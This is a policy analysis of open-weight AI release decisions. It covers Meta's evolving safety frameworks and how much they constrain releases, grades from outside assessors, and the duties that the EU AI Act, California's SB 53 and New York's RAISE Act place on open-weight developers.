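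An open-weight rival should be easier to judge than a closed one, because a company can download the model and test it. OpenAI's conditions would still make it hard for the company to respond to a dangerous open release with one of its own, because it would need stronger safeguards on its published weights than the rival had, and few safeguards survive retraining. OpenAI could more easily justify relaxing some filters on a hosted model.

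### What restraint can still achieve

Restraint is most useful to the public when the developer is ahead of other open-weight developers and it is uncertain whether they will catch up. Suppose releasing a model would cause 100 units of harm over several years. If the developer withholds it, there is a 20% chance that no rival publishes anything comparable, which prevents all 100 units. There is an 80% chance that a rival does so six months later, in which case the delay gives defenders time to prevent 10 units. The expected benefit of withholding the model is

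0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 units.

A developer that treated the rival's release as certain would count only 10. If a truly equivalent model was already public, the benefit would be close to zero.

This makes restraint by the leading open-weight developer especially valuable. Moonshot held that position in Raschka's comparison of general ability in early December 2026. Lambert placed Meta's Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese models, so Meta's decision to publish it probably mattered less, unless the model was ahead in a dangerous field.

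Delaying a release can also slow rivals. Other companies can fine-tune published weights or train their own models on the outputs, so a release may hasten the next dangerous model as well as add one now. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, whereas a developer cannot reverse a release if defences don't improve.

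Restraint may influence other developers, but the evidence is not encouraging. Petropoulos and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A lack of restraint may spread more easily. Because Microsoft's baseline includes available open-weight models, each new release by Meta could reduce the uplift Microsoft attributes to its own next model.

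A developer that publishes nothing may also lose influence. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies releasing open-weight models often shape industry standards, as Meta was starting to do with Llama. Publishing a safe model along with thorough tests might therefore improve other companies' practice more than withholding it.

Common rules are more promising, because restraint that would be almost useless from one company can be very effective when a group adopts it. If only one of three developers with equally dangerous models withholds its model, attackers can use the other two, but they have none if all three withhold theirs. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* notes that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so dividing the total risk equally would give each a tenth to a third. These shares overstate what one company can prevent if attackers can switch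 to another model, but with so few developers, an agreement would need only a few members.

Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could say that better precautions at that mine would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold every owner responsible, since otherwise none would have a reason to protect the worker.

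A company that has held back a model would lose little more by supporting a common rule, while one that has already published a similar model has a commercial reason to oppose it. But a rule that bound only American developers would leave out most of the companies that currently lead in open weights. It could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability if American models were ahead in it, and governments could use the delay to seek an agreement that included China.

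## Whether the frameworks constrain release decisions

A safety framework constrains a developer if the developer would have acted differently without it. The framework could lead it to cancel a release, delay it, or change its form, for example by offering a hosted service instead of public weights.

Let *u* be the chance that a developer would publish a model's weights without a framework, and *v* the chance that it publishes them with one. The framework's effect on release is *u* − *v*, which cannot exceed *u*. If a company had only a 20% chance of publishing the weights without a framework, even an unbreakable ban would change the outcome in at most one case in five.

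A framework can be useful without constraining a company's decisions. It may lead the company to document a decision it has already made, which gives outsiders something to criticise, or it may lead to better tests. Under its 2026 framework, for example, Meta keeps some evaluations away from the staff who train its models, so that they cannot tune a model to pass. But better tests constrain a company's decisions only if a bad result changes what the company does.

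If Meta wanted to release a model despite its 2025 framework, it could revise the threat scenarios, treat the model as out of scope, call the model's uplift insignificant, or ignore the framework without any outsider being able to tell.

### Revising the threat scenarios

Under the 2025 framework, Meta would pause development of a critical model and look for another barrier between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a scenario about that barrier and test the model again, which could move the model from critical to high. A model was critical if it uniquely enabled "at least one" scenario, but Meta counted only scenarios that were "potentially sufficient" to produce a catastrophe. Once Meta found another barrier, the original scenario was no longer sufficient, so it no longer counted.

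Suppose Meta rates a model critical because it lets a small, untrained group do laboratory work for a biological weapon that the group could not otherwise do. Meta's experts then conclude that the group still couldn't obtain a controlled ingredient, so Meta adds a scenario in which a model helps the group obtain it. The model fails at this, and its rating drops to high even though the model has not changed.

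The rationale is reasonable. A catastrophe requires every step to succeed, so a developer that knows of a solid barrier to one of them should take it into account. The route also only allowed development to resume, and Meta would still have had to reduce the risk to moderate before publishing the weights.

Meta would look for additional barriers only after a model had reached the critical level, when the company had the strongest incentive to find one. No outsider had to agree that the barrier was real. In the example, a corrupt supplier could remove the barrier without any help from AI. Meta could have reduced this problem by counting only barriers it had identified before testing, or by asking outside experts to confirm new ones.

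Meta dropped this route in 2026 and also has less need for it, because it can now continue developing a critical model if it has adequate safeguards. But it can still add, remove or change scenarios and re-evaluate models afterwards, so a milder version of the criticism still applies. The main check is a public change log in which Meta has to justify each revision. The log has entries only for February 2025 and April 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a version 1.1 last updated on 14 July 2025. The July changes may have been trivial, but anyone relying on the log would miss them.

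### Models outside the framework

In the introduction to its 2025 framework, Meta applied it to models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing models, but in the glossary it included only models that "exceed" them. A new model that only matches the most advanced ones would therefore be in scope under the introduction but not under the glossary, and one that falls slightly short would be out of scope under both. Meta did not disclose whether it had applied the framework to Llama 4.

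This was probably a drafting error. Meta was carrying out the Seoul commitments, which use the broader wording, and there is no sign that it ever relied on the narrower one. The more serious problem is that both definitions exclude a dangerous model that is slightly less capable than a rival's.

Meta largely fixed this in 2026 by broadening its definition. The definition now also includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as an earlier one that, without mitigations, could have contributed substantially to a catastrophe. This is especially useful for open weights. Meta rated the first Muse Spark high-risk before mitigations, so a later open model that was equally advanced would be in scope even if Meta had much stronger closed models by then.

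A small distilled model such as Muse Glimmer could still be out of scope if Meta expected it to be weaker than the model it came from. Meta makes that prediction itself, and the prediction could be wrong about a particular dangerous skill.

### Judgement by senior staff

Meta had no fixed measure of "significant" uplift in 2025, so experts assessed the evidence and senior staff approved the result. Two committees could therefore both follow the framework in good faith and reach different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory task from 10% to 16%. One committee might consider this significant and keep the model inside the company, while another might consider it modest and publish the weights. The framework would rule out a release only if the uplift was so large that nobody could plausibly call it insignificant.

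Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that thresholds are rarely quantitative anywhere in the industry, not only at Meta. The best argument for relying on judgement instead is that a company can train a model to stay just below a fixed threshold, or use a good score as an excuse to ignore other warning signs. Judgement can also make a company more cautious. Meta, for instance, would not rule out a high cyber rating for Muse Spark 1.1, even though the model did very badly on the hardest tests. These are good reasons to combine numbers with judgement, but not to leave that judgement entirely to the company's own employees.

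Meta's 2026 revision partly addresses the criticism. It includes a pass mark for the first round of hacking tests, but the Institute found no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks. Those were the risks Meta rated high for Muse Spark, so the rating that mattered most for an open release still depended on judgement.

Meta's board has no stated power over individual releases, whereas a board committee at OpenAI can reverse a decision. Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve a risk report if a comparison with competitors' risks played a major role in the decision to go ahead.

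### Whether anyone outside checks

When Meta published its framework in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy objected that nothing in the United States required the company to keep its promises. Meta consulted outside experts where it thought this appropriate, but nobody outside the company had to confirm that it had run the tests or acted on the results.

Meta has a better reply to this than closed developers do. In both versions of its framework, it points out that anyone can examine a model whose weights are public. If Meta claimed that an open model was bad at hacking, a university laboratory could download the model and check. However, it could check only after the release had become irreversible, and it would learn what the model can do but not whether Meta had tested it properly before release.

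Almost all of the criticism still applies to the 2026 revision. An internal team now reviews Meta's risk management, and outside organisations tested Muse Spark, but the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the framework. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year, which will check whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

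Government review could fill part of this gap. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that the White House was urging Meta to join a voluntary programme to which OpenAI, Google and others already submitted their latest models. Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety*, reported that in September Zuckerberg rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety, arguing that a lab that finds problems should "take the time that you need internally".

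### How outside assessors grade the developers

Two organisations have graded the frameworks in detail. One is SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for them. Meta's 2025 commitment to halt development scored 50%.

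The Future of Life Institute also grades what companies do. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The experts graded against absolute standards and could decide how much each indicator counted. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, with an A worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. The table shows the other eight companies, all of which have released model weights.

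| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | F |

The index does not cover Moonshot or Amazon, which released two of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Zhipu and Alibaba had not published safety frameworks but got a D- in that category because the reviewers gave them some credit for signing general commitments and having safety teams.

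These grades mainly measure what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A careless company with a detailed framework could therefore get a better grade than a careful one that publishes little. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own panel assigns the grades.

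A grade can improve while a framework becomes less restrictive. Meta got a D+ for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It rose to a C- in the July index, with praise for its threat modelling, although one reviewer criticised it for backsliding on its commitment to pause. A change this small could also reflect the reviewers' discretion or a new panel member. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement.

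### Judging the release record

The best evidence that a framework constrains release decisions would be a case in which a developer planned to publish a model, found that it crossed a threshold set in advance, and changed its plans despite some disadvantage to itself. The table shows how Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026 compares with this standard.

| Evidence of constraint | Muse Spark |
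|---|---|
| Meta would otherwise have published the weights | Doubtful; Zuckerberg had warned in 2025 that some models would stay closed, and Meta had commercial reasons to keep this one closed |
| The model crossed a threshold set in advance | Partly; Meta rated it high-risk, but under a framework dated one day before the launch |
| The framework stood in the way of an open release | Probably; Meta had to reduce the risk to moderate, and two of its three main mitigations required a hosted service |
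| Meta kept the weights closed until it had evidence of lower risk | Not shown; it later opened a successor without announcing a rating before mitigations |

The framework probably gave Meta a good reason not to publish the weights, but it affected the decision only if Meta would otherwise have published them. If the chance of that was 20%, the chance that the framework changed the decision was at most 20%. It may have been lower, because a company worried by the test results might have withheld the weights without a written policy.

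The date of the revision weakens the case further, because Meta's staff presumably knew many of the test results by the time they finished the new thresholds. Meta didn't need the revision for the closed launch, which the 2025 framework would also have allowed, but it cited yet another framework when it published Muse Spark Open. Rules that a company can rewrite around each launch do not constrain it very tightly, even if every revision is sensible.

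OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss is somewhat better evidence, because the company had already announced the release. But it is unclear whether the framework caused the delay or whether OpenAI would have run more tests anyway.

The frameworks have had a clearer effect on documentation than on release decisions. Meta published no risk rating for Llama 4, but it published ratings and detailed results for Muse Spark after committing to such reports. Such commitments could constrain releases somewhat in future, since a company may be more reluctant to release a model if it has to publish a bad rating.

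Meta's delay in opening Muse Spark 1.2 might be better evidence that its framework constrains releases than the closed launch in April, because Meta had already promised to release the weights. If Meta gave the open version additional safety training because the model had crossed a threshold for open release, the framework changed the release. But the delay may only reflect the time it took to prepare the weights. Meta could settle the question by publishing the dates of the test results and the decisions that followed.

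## What the law requires of open-weight developers

The companies that made the Seoul commitments could decide how to keep them. The European Union and California have since required some of the same steps, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws bans open release. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks whether or not they publish the weights. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

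### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that supply a general-purpose AI model in the EU as part of their business. Uploading weights for free download can count. The company that does so is the model's "provider" and has four basic duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the authorities on request
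- give documentation to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that open models help research and that published weights already provide a lot of transparency. The copyright duties remain because weights reveal little about the training data.

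To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Licences that limit use to research or require large users to get a separate agreement don't qualify. The provider may ban particularly dangerous uses if the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target anyone, which makes this rule looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

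*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) says the exemption rewards Meta's split between open and closed models. It is doubtful that the exemption covers Muse Spark Open, because the model's licence requires companies above a revenue limit to reach a separate agreement with Meta. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence fits the exemption much better.

### Models with systemic risk

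The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the abilities of the most advanced models. This makes sense because the exemption is based on transparency, and publishing a model's weights helps outsiders understand it without making it less useful to an attacker.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of the training computation is

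6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

A model that uses 42 billion parameters per token, as Muse Spark Open does, would reach the limit after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer also count toward the limit.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing limit or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category. As with the Seoul definition, a dangerous open model could fall outside the category if it is somewhat behind the most advanced ones. However, the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, even one below the computing limit.

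Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs, is another possible gap. The provider doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model, though it must count the computation used to generate any private training data with that model. A small distilled model could therefore stay below the limit while containing some of the larger model's dangerous knowledge.

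### What the Code of Practice asks for

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out the steps in its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

A company that signs the chapter must have a safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, based on the model's abilities, and explain why the company considers a given level acceptable. Meta's biological thresholds, which depend largely on judgement, might not be measurable enough. The company must also record the reasons for every revision and give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these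 models.

The risk assessment must always cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in its risk scenarios. If those attackers could fine-tune the published weights, testing only the unmodified model would not be enough. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and normally requires independent outside testers.

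Safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, well enough for the way the company plans to release the model. This is the most demanding provision for open weights, because ordinary refusal training doesn't meet it. A company without a durable safeguard would have to show that the model is acceptable even with its refusals removed, and must not publish the weights if it can't. Samwald and colleagues list keeping the weights private at first as one possible safeguard.

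Several duties change once the weights are public:

| Duty | After publication |
|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Ends for that model |
| Monitor the model | Continues, but the company has to rely on sources such as public forums, malware and user reports, because it has no logs from private copies |
| Give outside researchers access | Anyone can study the released version, but the company may still have to provide a version with fewer safeguards |
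| Report serious incidents | Continues; the first report is due 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
| Update the risk report | Continues if new evidence undermines the reasons for release |
| Withdraw a model whose risk is unacceptable | The company can stop distributing it, but the existing copies remain |

A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption is reasonable only if the public model is at least as capable in every dangerous field.

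It is unclear when monitoring ends. Under the Code, it lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer could argue that it retired an open model by deleting its own download page, even though other sites still offered copies. But Samwald and colleagues tell readers to interpret the chapter in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which weighs against that argument.

The Code also limits arguments about marginal risk. A signatory can skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before July 2025, or its developer must have completed the full assessment and sent a report to the AI Office. The signatory must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model. A developer therefore can't avoid these steps by pointing to a similar model that a rival recently released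 without testing.

### Meta's refusal to sign

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Meta announced that it would not sign it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also shared European companies' concern that the rules would hold back advanced AI in Europe.

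Kaplan had a point, because the Code is more detailed than the Act, which requires risk assessment in general terms. The Code specifies measures such as free access for outside researchers and a limit of 30 business days on how long a company can usually delay publication of the researchers' findings. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that refuses to sign it still has all its duties under the Act.

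*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the list, so most leading open-weight developers would have to show in some other way that they comply.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must explain to the AI Office how its measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for Meta. This weakens the argument that companies are free to ignore the Code, but it also partly supports Kaplan's complaint.

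### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Muse Spark Open was released after enforcement began, so the extension does not cover it.

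The AI Office can demand information from a company, test its model, require safeguards, and order the company to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and may use these powers if discussions are not enough.

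A recall order cannot remove private copies of an open-weight model, so the AI Office will have much more influence if it raises concerns before release. The Office encourages companies to cooperate informally during training.

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, to 2027 and 2028, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The law did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026 and labels amendments, shows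 no change to the open-source exemption or its limit.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million.

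A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for it, chooses mitigations and protects unreleased weights. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators.

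The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It excludes risks from information that people could easily get from public sources other than AI models.

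Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which would hurt a small company but is at most 0.2% of what the developers with the heaviest duties earn each year.

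SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company whose framework allows a dangerous release can publish the weights and still comply. The main change is that a company's published framework is now enforceable.

Meta easily exceeds the revenue limit, so the law would cover it once it began training a model above the computing limit. It would then have to justify changes such as its move to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and the attorney general could act if Meta released a model in breach of its own rules.

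New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed in June would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same revenue limit and similar duties to publish and follow a framework.

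New York's law differs in a few ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. New York has no general exemption for open weights either.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models. That month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A general override would have to come from Congress or the courts, and neither appears to have provided one.

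### A US model with a European fine-tune

Suppose a US company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 10^26 operations, then does a little extra safety training that takes the model over the California law's threshold. The company offers the weights worldwide under a licence that requires businesses above a certain size to pay.

In the EU, the company can't use the open-source exemption, both because of its licence and because the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. It must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, fulfil all the basic duties, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. In California, it must publish and follow a framework, report on the new model and disclose incidents. From January 2027, it would have similar duties in New York if it offered the model there.

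A German software firm then fine-tunes the model on 40 billion tokens of engineering documents. If the model uses 42 billion parameters per token, this takes about 10^22 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations here, more than 3,000 times what the firm used.

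| | US developer | German firm, 10^22 operations | German firm, 4 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the model | All basic and systemic-risk duties | None as a model provider | Basic duties for its changes, plus systemic-risk duties for the modified model |
| California duties | Framework, model report and incident reports | None | None, because its own training used less than 10^26 operations |
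| Licence | Sets the terms | Must follow them | Must follow them |

The German firm may still have duties for the product it builds with the model. If it offers a chatbot, for example, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If the US company had clearly excluded the EU from its licence, the German firm would become the model's provider by putting that product on the European market. A small company could then have duties designed for companies that train frontier models.

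New York would probably treat the German firm much as California does, because its amended law follows California's. The original bill, passed in June 2025, also covered some expensive models distilled from frontier models.

The one-third rule protects ordinary businesses, but a firm could remove all of a model's refusals while staying far below the limit. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the German firm's total. The Commission makes large modifiers responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk. By that reasoning, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and test for them before release.

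### Whether the duties are fair to open developers

The case against these duties is that lawmakers designed them mostly for hosted services, which a developer can monitor and withdraw. Outside evaluations and reports cost money, and an open-weight developer may earn nothing from the people who use its model. A company can avoid much of the burden by excluding Europe or keeping its weights private, but either choice would hurt the researchers and small firms that benefit most from open models. Özcan and colleagues note that there are few studies of the economic benefits of open-weight AI, though they cite research suggesting that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

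The cost argument is weaker for the models subject to the strictest rules. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A company that can pay for this can usually afford a serious safety evaluation. The Code also lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. A university that fine-tunes an existing model will rarely come near any of the thresholds.

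The argument against exemptions is that they would apply the weakest rules to the models that are hardest to control. An open-weight developer can't correct a mistake after release, so it has a greater need for rigorous evaluation. Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

On balance, the EU is right to end its exemption for systemic-risk models. The remaining exemption mostly spares developers of less powerful models paperwork, and it would be a serious problem only if a distilled or slightly outdated model had dangerous abilities and the Commission failed to designate it. The objection about control is fair, but it justifies shifting effort from monitoring to tests before release, not excusing open developers from both. The Code already does this to some extent by requiring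 safeguards that withstand fine-tuning.

California and New York treat open and closed developers alike, but they let each company set the decisive risk threshold. A developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework, because vague commitments are harder to violate. The EU's Code is stronger because signatories must define measurable levels of risk and justify them to a regulator.

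These rules are hardest to enforce against Chinese developers. The AI Act covers them if they offer their models in Europe, but the AI Office may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business there. China's own rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, those rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.
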